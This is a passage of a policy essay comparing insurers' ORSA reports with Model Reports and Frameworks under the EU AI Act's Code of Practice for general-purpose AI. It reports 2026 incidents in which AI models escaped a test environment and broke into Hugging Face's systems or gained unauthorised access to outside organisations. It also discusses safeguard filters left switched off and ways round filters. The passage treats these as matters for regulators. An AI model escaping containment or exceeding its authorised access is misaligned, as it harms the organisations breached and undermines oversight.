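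The match between the ORSA record and Measure 10.1 is looser. A Signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safeguards for at least ten years after release, and provide them if the AI Office asks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Measure 10.1 also covers documentation duties in an annex to the AI Act, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code has to keep much of this material too. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions, but may keep the information in different places and compile it only on request.

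EIOPA expects an outsider to be able to evaluate an insurer's whole assessment from the record. The Code sets a similar standard for evaluations, which other researchers should be able to reproduce, but Measure 10.1 sets none for the reasoning from results to decision. That reasoning would include why the invented developer put the second tier at 40% and the safety margin at 30%. If the developer explained these choices only in emails, it could reconstruct its reasoning later, but that account might be tidier than the original.

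The supervisory report and the Model Report are the closest match, though the Model Report contains more raw evidence. The Model Report has no counterpart to the last item in Article 306, which covers how far the SCR fails to reflect the insurer's risks, because no public body has calculated a standard figure from which an AI developer could deviate.

The internal report has no real counterpart. The Code mentions leaders clearly communicating the Framework to staff as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but that would tell staff about the company's rules, not the results for a particular model. Developers do have internal documents that partly serve the same purpose. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal reports on safeguards go to its Safety Advisory Group. This group of company leaders advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, so the readership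 is much narrower than "all relevant staff". All full-time Anthropic employees receive the unredacted version of the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but it sets goals for future safety work.

This gap could matter. The invented developer's conclusion about biology depends on its safeguards. Suppose the most important one is a filter on the model's answers. An engineer building a faster version of the product might switch the filter off for some requests without knowing that the Model Report's conclusion depends on it. A developer could make that mistake less likely by writing a short internal report, like the one the flood insurer's underwriters receive about the valley, and the Code doesn't prevent this.

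### Checking the match against developers' frameworks

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling et al., 2025) is an early comparison of this kind. It sets excerpts from the public documents of more than a dozen companies beside each safety and security measure. It uses the Code's third draft, which had 16 safety and security commitments, while the final text has ten. Several of the companies have also rewritten their documents since, so the report is now mainly useful for showing what developers did before the Code applied.

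OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the most direct public counterpart to an ORSA policy. It is both the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code and the company's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. A model falls in the second weapons tier, for example, if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

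OpenAI runs tests before deployment with pass marks set in advance. Failing some of these tests can rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a model that passes them hasn't necessarily reached it. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". As a safety margin, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out.

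The risks that OpenAI covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This definition sets the size of the loss but leaves the probability that the company would accept as a matter of judgement, whereas for the SCR an insurer works out the loss at a fixed probability of one year in 200.

The public summary doesn't seem to meet the Code in two places. First, it contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, although Measure 4.1 requires them for all four named risks. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the Code doesn't allow a Signatory to replace the tiers for this reason.

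The second problem concerns cyber offence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. Given suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it. The third and highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has nearly the same description. Measure 4.1 requires at least one cyber tier that the model hasn't reached, and the summary has none if Astra has reached the third. OpenAI may have dealt with both problems in the full Framework that it gives the AI Office.

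OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (July 2026), which describes how the company's practice fits the Code, supports the match between documents. It presents the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing serious risks and the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the link to legal requirements. It also mentions the Model Spec, a public document on how the company shapes its models' behaviour, which corresponds to the specification in Measure 7.1. But the paper is a policy statement with no example of a risk that OpenAI accepted or refused to accept, so it can't show how well the reasoning in a Model Report works.

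OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* can also restrict releases. Under the 2025 version, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at "Critical" it needs safeguards during development as well. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

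Anthropic's best-known document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a worse match. The July 2026 version lists capability thresholds and, for each, what any frontier developer should be able to show. At the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, but it declines to promise that it will follow all the recommendations on the list regardless of what competitors do. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping its own models' risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

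*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers honesty about such constraints better on balance than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. But a policy with this reservation can't serve as a Framework under the Code. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competitors' actions, although a Signatory could try to write one into its own criteria.

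Anthropic addresses the Californian law and other regulatory requirements in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the company's plan for complying with that law covered the evaluation of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and the response to incidents. This compliance document is therefore a better counterpart to an ORSA policy than the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is closer to an insurer's published views on how its whole industry should manage risk, combined with the insurer's own plans.

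The evidence for Google DeepMind is older. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compare the Code's measures on safeguards and release decisions with the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. For Google DeepMind, they use version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. The comparison supports treating company frameworks as counterparts to the Code's Framework in general, but it provides little evidence about current practice. Anthropic, for instance, has replaced the version that the institute used.

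### Safeguards where an insurer has capital

The flood insurer's report compares own funds of €390 million with a need of €340 million. In a Model Report, safeguards correspond to own funds, and the risk tier determines how strong the safeguards need to be. The developer then argues that they are strong enough.

There is a good case for treating these as the same kind of reasoning, because both firms work out what their risks require, compare it with what they have, and add a margin they chose beforehand. The insurer's figure also depends on judgement and can look more certain than it is. An ORSA also deals with some matters in words instead of figures. The flood insurer put no figure on the risk of losing customers, and it gave a written justification for its contracts with loss adjusters. A Model Report relies on written reasoning for nearly everything.

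The first objection is that capital absorbs a loss whatever its cause, including causes nobody thought of, while a safeguard works only against the kinds of misuse or failure it can detect or block. If the valley flood costs €260 million instead of the estimated €200 million, the insurer's own funds still pay for it. But if someone publishes a reliable way round the invented developer's filter, the success rate could rise from 22% back to 36% for every user on the same day.

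Losses measured in money can also be added up. The insurer combined its flood losses with all its other losses in one formula that its supervisor can check. Measure 4.1 requires a developer to judge its overall systemic risk too, but the developer can't add a second-tier biology risk to a first-tier cyber risk because they have no common unit.

Verbal estimates of likelihood are hard to combine, even within a single risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of its periodic assessment, concludes that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two of which use the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Four weaker claims can add up to strong support if they are independent of each other, but to much less if they all rely on the same tests. The insurer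 faces the same question when it decides how far floods and other losses coincide, but the effect of its answer is visible in the total.

Developers have found it difficult to quantify their margins as well. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold buffer for further scaling between its tests and a dangerous capability. In October 2024, the company admitted that in one domain its evaluations weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Judging whether a model is below a threshold also became harder as capabilities grew and the judgement mattered more. Anthropic (2026), the public log of changes to the policy, added in February that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research had come to require "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

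A supervisor also needs to compare companies. Two insurers' solvency ratios are roughly comparable because the law defines the calculation. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argued that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that partly come from the providers and are hard to compare. In her view, providers choose what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as choices. This is slightly overstated for Signatories, which must justify their acceptance criteria and keep track of key decisions. But two Signatories can each thoroughly justify their tiers even if those tiers have little in common. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

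On balance, the two reports follow similar reasoning, but the AI Office shouldn't give a developer's conclusion the weight that an insurance supervisor can give a solvency figure. It would do better to read a Model Report as a supervisor reads the parts of an ORSA that contain no figures, asking what evidence supports each step and what would happen if that step failed. Requiring a single figure in euros would probably make matters worse for now, because it would rest mostly on assumptions, such as the number of people who want to build a weapon. Developers could still give numbers where they have them, such as how many hours testers spent attacking a safeguard and how often they succeeded.

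OpenAI is moving towards more structured arguments of this kind, although it takes its model from other industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

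## The whole firm or one model: group ORSAs and Anthropic's Risk Report

The flood insurer's ORSA covers everything the company does, and EIOPA considers it crucial that the board knows about all material risks, including those the SCR leaves out. The invented developer's Model Report covers one model. If the developer has four models with systemic risk on the market, it normally writes four reports, and it doesn't have to state in any of them how much risk it creates in total.

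### Groups of insurers

Many insurers belong to a group, and a group can be financially weaker than its members' separate ORSAs suggest. Under Guideline 15, the insurer or holding company at the top of the group designs a group ORSA that covers the material risks from every entity in the group.

Suppose a holding company owns the flood insurer as well as a sister company that insures shops and factories and a reinsurer based outside the EU. The flood insurer has bought its cover for flood losses between €120 million and €200 million from the reinsurer. The sister company has customers in the same valley and expects the 1-in-200-year flood to cost it €50 million.

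| € million | Flood loss | All other risks | Total need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood insurer, with reinsurance | 120 | 275 | 300 |
| Sister company | 50 | 120 | 130 |
| Reinsurer outside the EU | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Group | 250 | 306 | 395 |

The last row adds up the flood losses, because a single flood causes all of them, and treats the three companies' other risks as independent. The group needs €395 million, well below the three companies' combined €530 million, so it benefits from diversification. But treating the three companies as wholly independent would give only about €342 million, which is €53 million too little. The reinsurance contract lowered the flood insurer's own need from €340 million to €300 million, but it doesn't lower the group's need, because another company in the group pays the €80 million.

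Guideline 17 covers such problems. It requires the group to assess the risks specific to it and how its companies depend on each other, and it states that some risks grow at group level.

Capital can also be in the wrong company. The reinsurer might hold €50 million more than it needs, and the flood insurer might need that money after a flood, but the reinsurer's local supervisor could forbid the transfer until the reinsurer has paid its own claims. EIOPA therefore expects the record of a group ORSA to describe where the group could find capital, whether that capital is available and transferable, and any planned transfer that would materially affect one of the companies. Guideline 20 extends this to business outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The group has to assess risks there as consistently as those inside it, and look especially closely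 at whether capital could be transferred out.

Separate guidelines cover group solvency. A revised version applies from 30 January 2027, according to EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on group solvency* (2026).

### The single ORSA document

Each insurer in a group must produce its own ORSA in addition to the group's. A group with insurers in fifteen countries could therefore write sixteen reports that overlap a good deal. Solvency II lets it write a single ORSA document instead, covering the group and at least some of its subsidiaries for the same date and period. The group supervisor, the national authority that leads supervision of the whole group and shares the results with the other authorities, must approve this first.

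Approval is required because a group report saves the group work but could harm a subsidiary's customers. People in the valley have a claim on the flood insurer and generally none on its parent, which may let a subsidiary fail. The valley is the main subject of the flood insurer's own report. It might get only a paragraph in a long group document, and a supervisor who cares mostly about the flood insurer could miss it.

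The application contents required by Guideline 19 fit this explanation. The parent lists the subsidiaries the document will cover and says why it chose them. It describes how each subsidiary's board takes part in the assessment and approves the result, and how the group supervisor can separate out the individual assessments for the other supervisors. It also indicates what needs translating, since a supervisor may ask for the part about its own insurer in its own language. EIOPA expects any group that wants to use this option to have highly consistent processes across the group.

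### What counts as one model

A Model Report covers one model in all its versions. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, counts as the same model, whatever the product is called. If the invented developer sells a version with its biology filter to the public and one without it to vetted laboratories, both belong in one report. Samwald and colleagues require that report to describe each version on the market or in use, and how the versions differ in their safeguards and risks. The developer updates the report when it trains the model further or gives it new tools. A new pre-training run produces a new model, which needs its own report.

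The Code loosens this rule in two places. First, a Signatory may write one report for several models if the risk assessment or safeguards of one can't be understood without reference to the others. Suppose the invented developer sells a small, fast model that passes difficult questions to a larger one, and the larger one also checks the small one's answers before the user sees them. Test results for the small model alone would mean little, so a joint report makes sense. The joint report resembles the single ORSA document, except that the developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to use it. The developer decides for itself whether the condition holds, and the AI Office can object once it has the report.

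The other relief is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, under conditions set out in Appendix 2. The existing model, the "safe reference model", must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know it well enough to make the comparison. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no other known difference that would make it more dangerous.

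A developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. A cheaper model that is worse than the flagship at everything would probably qualify for every risk. A model for programmers that has the same biology scores as the flagship but is better at finding software flaws might qualify for weapons risk but not for cyber offence.

The developer still has to write a Model Report and justify the comparison in it. But if the model qualifies for every risk, the developer doesn't have to send the AI Office a new version every six months or publish a summary. For any risk where the model qualifies, the developer also doesn't have to give independent external evaluators free access to the model after release.

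This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but it compares only two models at a time, so it can't detect accumulation. Ten models that are each no riskier than the reference model may together reach far more people than it did. An insurer would have the same problem if it approved each new house in the valley because that house was no more exposed than the one next door.

### Anthropic's Risk Report

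Anthropic's Risk Report is the closest thing to a firm-wide ORSA that an AI developer has published. Anthropic says the first edition, released in February 2026, evaluated how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose in several categories. The 186-page second edition followed on 14 August.

Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, requires each Risk Report to cover Anthropic's models and actions as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August edition used 15 July, the earliest date allowed. The report must include every model that is publicly available on that date, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically falls into this second group.

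Under this rule, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model in August, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it, although it appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model, Mythos 5. Staff already relied on it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to 吕's *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (Yicai, 2026). On an internal test of 449 real research problems from the company, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

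The policy requires the report to cover four threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. For each, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards.

- **Misalignment.** Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason (Axios).
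- **Automated research.** The rating stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had become too good for the company's best task-based tests, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but had not doubled its pace.
- **Known weapons.** This rating worsened too, though not beyond "low", after Anthropic found that some of its filters had been off for months.

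In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from automated research was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By 10 November, Anthropic's stock-market filing reportedly said that the company "has met" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, while an earlier version said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This comes from a Swedish news item, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays another organisation's reading of the filing.

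The Risk Report covers more models than a Model Report but fewer kinds of risk. It does not have to cover offensive cyber operations or harmful manipulation, two of the four risks that the Code names. It is therefore firm-wide only in the models it covers, whereas an ORSA covers all of an insurer's material risks.

The Модel Report and the Risk Report also argue for different conclusions. A Model Report applies criteria set in advance, whereas in a Risk Report Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. Those benefits may include the benefits of its own continued work at the frontier. A large enough benefit could therefore justify a risk that fixed criteria would rule out. The ORSA is closer to the Model Report here, since the flood insurer can't make up for a shortfall in own funds by citing the benefits of flood insurance.

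The Risk Report's circulation inside the company resembles an ORSA's more than anything in the Code does. Anthropic commits in its policy to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. Insurers write a similar internal report for their own people, but the Code doesn't require one.

### What separate reports can miss

The failure of Anthropic's filters shows why it matters whether an assessment covers the whole firm or one model. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from giving out dangerous biological information. 吕 reports that about 50,000 outside contractors could use the models without this protection and exchanged about 133 million messages with them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon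 filters off* gives the same message count. The setting also switched off logging, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

The fault was in the company's systems, not in any one model. If a developer wrote only Model Reports, it would have to correct the report for every affected model, and readers would have to notice that the corrections shared a cause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists more disclosures of this type, including one about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

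Security against theft raises the same issue. Suppose four Model Reports each put the chance of model theft at 2% a year, and all four models sit on the same network. The AI Office may then be looking at a single event that has a 2% chance and would expose all four models, rather than four separate thefts. An insurer faces the same difference between one flood in the valley and 8,000 burst pipes.

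The Code partly addresses this, because the Framework applies across the company. At least once a year, a Signatory must assess whether it has followed the Framework and whether the Framework is adequate for all its models (Samwald and colleagues). That should identify a setting that disabled a safeguard for eleven months. But the assessment checks the company's procedures, and the Signatory doesn't have to combine its models' risks into an overall estimate.

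Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose the laboratory task from the invented developer's biology test has two halves. With model A, volunteers complete the first half 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time. With model B, those rates are reversed. If the halves are independent, a person using either model alone finishes the whole task 24% of the time, below the developer's 30% threshold for its second tier. Someone who uses A for the first half and B for the second finishes 64% of the time. Both Model Reports could be correct while the company sells a combination far above its own limit. Under the Code, developers should consider the other software into which a model may be integrated, so a careful developer might test the pair, but nothing in the structure of a single-model report would lead it to do so.

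### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Andrš uses the incident to argue that companies can't assume that models they never release fall outside the AI Act.

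Such models arguably fall outside the Act, because its duties apply to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business. A model that only the developer's own staff use doesn't seem to meet that description. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

The case for including them relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. It treats a model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own product and that product is on the market. It excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model doing essential internal work may therefore be covered.

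Model 2 would be a hard case. Claude models write the vast majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, so internal AI as a whole looks essential to the company's products. Anthropic could reply that Model 2 in particular is not essential because the company would manage with Mythos 5. It could add that a recital helps to interpret the articles but can't create a duty that they don't contain.

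The narrower reading seems to fit the wording of the articles better, but the wider one fits the Act's purpose better, since the model that broke in at Hugging Face was not for sale and that did not make the people there any safer. Under the wider reading, a developer would owe a Model Report by the time it begins using the model for essential work, which could be months before any release.

Even on the narrow reading, the AI Office learns something about internal models. In the Model Report, a Signatory must describe how its own staff use a released model, and outline how it intends to develop that model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. A Model Report on Mythos 5 might therefore have given some indication of Model 2, but would not have had to include any test results for Model 2.

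This gap could soon matter more. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause protects the public from misuse of the new models, but if a company keeps developing models during a pause, its most capable ones will exist only inside the company, and no release will trigger a report on them.

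California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

### The case for one report per model

A report on a single model has to justify a decision, which for the invented developer is whether to sell the model. A firm-wide report isn't tied to a single decision like this. Anthropic's policy requires the company to look back at internal deployments that took place between Risk Reports and discuss whether they still appear reasonable. This helps the company learn from mistakes, but by then staff have been using the model for weeks or months.

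Evidence is also easier to follow when it concerns a single model. In Anthropic's internal research test, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than its successor Mythos 5, so even closely related models can differ in ways that a single verdict on the company would hide. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August Risk Report concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2, and the report's contents list shows about a page for all the other models. This is reasonable if the strongest models pose most of the risk, but a supervisor with a question about one of the others would learn little from it.

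The reports also differ in timing. The AI Office normally receives a Model Report by the day the model goes on sale. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, regardless of release dates, so a new model could be in use for nearly six months before one covers it. To address this gap, the company also publishes separate analyses between reports. It publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models.

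With that addition, Anthropic's voluntary system assesses both single models and the whole firm. Insurance also has both levels, since the flood insurer writes its own ORSA and its parent writes one for the group. The Code has a report on the single model, but its company-wide check covers procedures and not the combined risk of all the company's models. A Signatory could fill much of that gap by using the yearly assessment of its Framework to estimate the combined risk, including the risk from models it has not released.

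## Regular and triggered updates: the pandemic and the AI incidents of 2026

The flood insurer calculated its need of €340 million as of a single date, and the fictional developer tested its model before release. Either result can go out of date within weeks, for instance if bond prices fall or somebody finds a way around a safeguard. Both regimes therefore require a new assessment at regular intervals, and sooner if specified events occur.

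### The insurer's calendar

Article 45(5) of the directive, which EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment* reproduces, requires insurers to perform an ORSA regularly, and without any delay after a significant change in their risk profile. Until January 2027, the directive itself sets no fixed interval, and the yearly minimum comes from Guideline 14 of EIOPA's ORSA guidelines.

An insurer may need to repeat the assessment more often than that. Its ORSA policy must justify the interval, taking particular account of how much its solvency needs fluctuate compared with its capital. A company whose own funds are twice its need can absorb swings between two ORSAs that would be too large for a company at 103%. The policy must also name in advance the triggers for an extra ORSA. The flood insurer might list a fall in own funds below the board's limit, a flood that costs more than €50 million, and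 the takeover of another company. Such a list would make it harder for managers to argue in a bad month that nothing significant has happened.

Article 312 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35 then gives the insurer two weeks from the conclusion of the ORSA to send its supervisor the report. This deadline doesn't limit how long the assessment takes, so an insurer that spent five months on an extra ORSA could still file on time. A supervisor that objected would have to argue that five months is not "without any delay".

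Directive (EU) 2025/2 writes the yearly ORSA into Solvency II but lets "small and non-complex" insurers and certain captives perform one only every two years. Captives are insurers that a company owns to cover its own group's risks. Insurers using the two-year option must still repeat the ORSA without delay after a significant change, and the supervisor can require a shorter interval if an insurer's circumstances call for it.

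To count as small and non-complex, an insurer that sells only non-life cover must meet all of these conditions for two financial years in a row:

- It collects no more than €100 million a year in premiums.
- Its premiums from other member states are below €20 million or below 10% of the total.
- Its claims and costs average less than its premiums over three years.
- Shipping, aviation, goods in transit, credit and suretyship bring in no more than 30% of premiums.
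- Its capital requirements for market risk and some related risks come to no more than 20% of its investments.
- Reinsurance that it sells to other insurers makes up no more than half of its premiums.
- It complies with the SCR.

For life insurers, the main size limit is €1 billion of technical provisions. Insurers with an internal model never qualify. An insurer that meets the conditions notifies its supervisor. The supervisor normally has two months to object, and may do so if the insurer has more than 5% of the national market. Article 29d also allows other insurers to apply for the two-year interval, but they need the supervisor's approval first.

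The flood insurer, with an SCR of €300 million, almost certainly collects too much in premiums to qualify. But a much smaller company whose insured homes are all in the same valley might qualify, because none of the conditions measures how close together the insured buildings are. Its supervisor would have to notice this and demand a yearly ORSA.

### The developer's calendar

A developer's calendar starts with the release of a model, when the Model Report is due. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

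- One of the conditions that the developer named in advance has come true.
- The model has changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have improved materially.

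An update involves a full risk assessment, although the developer can keep the parts that still hold. The updated report also needs a log of what has changed and why. If the developer changes the model, it must finish the update before offering the changed version to customers. Otherwise, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

The developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. No update is due if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every risk.

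The developer sends each update within five business days of confirming it, after the company's own approvals. The extension of up to 15 business days in return for an interim report also applies to updates. Like the insurer's two weeks, these periods start only once the company has finished its work.

A developer must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk. The yearly assessment of the Framework is due 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it. In the assessment, the developer considers how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, lists and explains every departure from the Framework, and plans remedies for any that could happen again.

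| | ORSA | Model Report | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular interval | 1 year, or 2 years for some insurers from 2027 | 6 months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | 12 months |
| Reason for an earlier one | Significant change in the risk profile | Justification materially undermined | Adequacy or adherence materially undermined |
| Time to finish after such an event | "Without any delay" | "Reasonable", but before launch if the developer changes the model | No fixed period |
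| Time to send it once finished | 2 weeks | 5 business days, with a possible delay of up to 15 | 5 business days |

An insurer has to update its report when its risks change, whereas a developer has to update when anything weakens the argument in its report. If a new study puts the average flood claim in the valley at €30,000, the flood insurer's capital need rises to about €365 million, even though it insures the same buildings for the same customers. The insurer could argue that its risk profile hasn't changed and that it only knows more about it. A developer couldn't use this argument, because evidence that an assessment was materially inaccurate is itself a ground for an update. An insurer can remove the doubt by listing such findings as triggers in its ORSA policy.

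### How supervisors treated COVID-19

The pandemic affected every insurer in Europe at the same time, so supervisors had to decide whether it counted as a significant change for all of them. In its *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), EIOPA expected each insurer to keep checking whether it needed an extra ORSA, but did not ask all of them for one. Its examples of what to look for were material changes in market or credit risk, material changes in results in the types of insurance that the pandemic affected most, and major changes to products, plans or the business model.

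This approach suited the pandemic, which affected insurers very differently. A company that insured concerts against cancellation received many claims, while a motor insurer's customers stayed at home and had fewer accidents.

The flood insurer might have needed an extra ORSA even if no customer had made a claim because of the virus. Suppose that in March 2020 it had own funds of €390 million and a need of €340 million, and that falling markets then cost it €40 million. The remaining €350 million would still be 117% of the SCR, so the company would comply with the law. But it would be only 103% of the company's own need, below the board's limit of 110%. If the company's policy named that limit as a trigger, it would have to start an extra ORSA.

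EIOPA also allowed an insurer to limit an extra ORSA to the areas that had changed, such as continued compliance with the SCR. The flood insurer could have recalculated its own funds and market risk and left its flood analysis unchanged. An insurer that was unsure whether it needed an extra ORSA could discuss this with its supervisor.

EIOPA expected most insurers to look at least three years ahead, whether they covered the pandemic in an extra ORSA or the regular one. Materially exposed insurers should test several degrees of severity. Insurers also had to consider lawsuits over whether their policies covered pandemic losses, the role of state support, and possible limits on dividends. If a scenario put SCR compliance in doubt within three months, they needed to plan countermeasures and consider whether those measures would still be available in a crisis.

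EIOPA did not publish the statement until July 2021, about 16 months after the first lockdowns. It wrote in its announcement, *Supervisory statement on the ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), that it expected most insurers to have already covered the pandemic in an ORSA. The statement could therefore improve later ORSAs, but insurers had made their first decisions about timing without it.

Insurance Europe's *No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021) argued that existing rules already covered most of the requirements in EIOPA's draft statement, and that the pandemic was not a new risk in itself but affected risks that insurers already had. The industry federation was largely right about the rules, since EIOPA based its expectations on Article 45 as it stood. But a large change in existing risks is enough to require a new ORSA, so the federation's point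 about the pandemic doesn't weaken the case for one.

The statement shows what EIOPA expected of insurers but gives no figures on how many performed an extra ORSA. EIOPA meant its recommendations to apply, with adaptations, to similar situations in future. From 2027, the directive will also name pandemics among the developments that insurers have to consider in an ORSA.

### The incidents of summer 2026

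OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The AI Office later sent both companies requests for information.

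Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree. If the Act covers the incidents, or if they are also relevant to models already on the market, the companies may have had to update their Model Reports.

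An incident requires an update only if it materially undermines the developer's reasons for accepting a model's risks, and the developer has to assess whether it does. The internal research model involved in OpenAI's incident may never have needed a Model Report. But the Code also counts incidents involving a "similar model", one the developer assumes has materially similar capabilities, tendencies and tools. A released model from the same family could easily fit that description.

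The definition also covers other companies' models. Google and Mistral AI, for example, would in principle have had to consider whether the news about Hugging Face undermined their own Model Reports, much as every insurer had to consider the pandemic. Near misses count too, so a developer can't avoid the question by arguing that an incident wasn't serious enough.

The answer depends on the safety argument in the Model Report. Suppose a developer argued that its model was safe because it reliably stays within the limits users set. If a closely related model then broke out of a test environment, the escape would seriously weaken that argument. If the developer had instead relied on controls around the public product that the test environment lacked, its argument might still hold, but the developer would have to check that those controls could stop the same behaviour.

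Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August. This is some public evidence that the incidents matter to its risk assessment, and it would be hard for the company to argue that they have no bearing on what it told the AI Office. It could still conclude that a low risk is acceptable, but it should explain that conclusion in an update. Updates were probably due for released models closely related to those in the incidents, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies sent any.

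### Incident reports

An incident report has a different purpose and much shorter deadlines. Under Measure 9.3, a Signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within:

- two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
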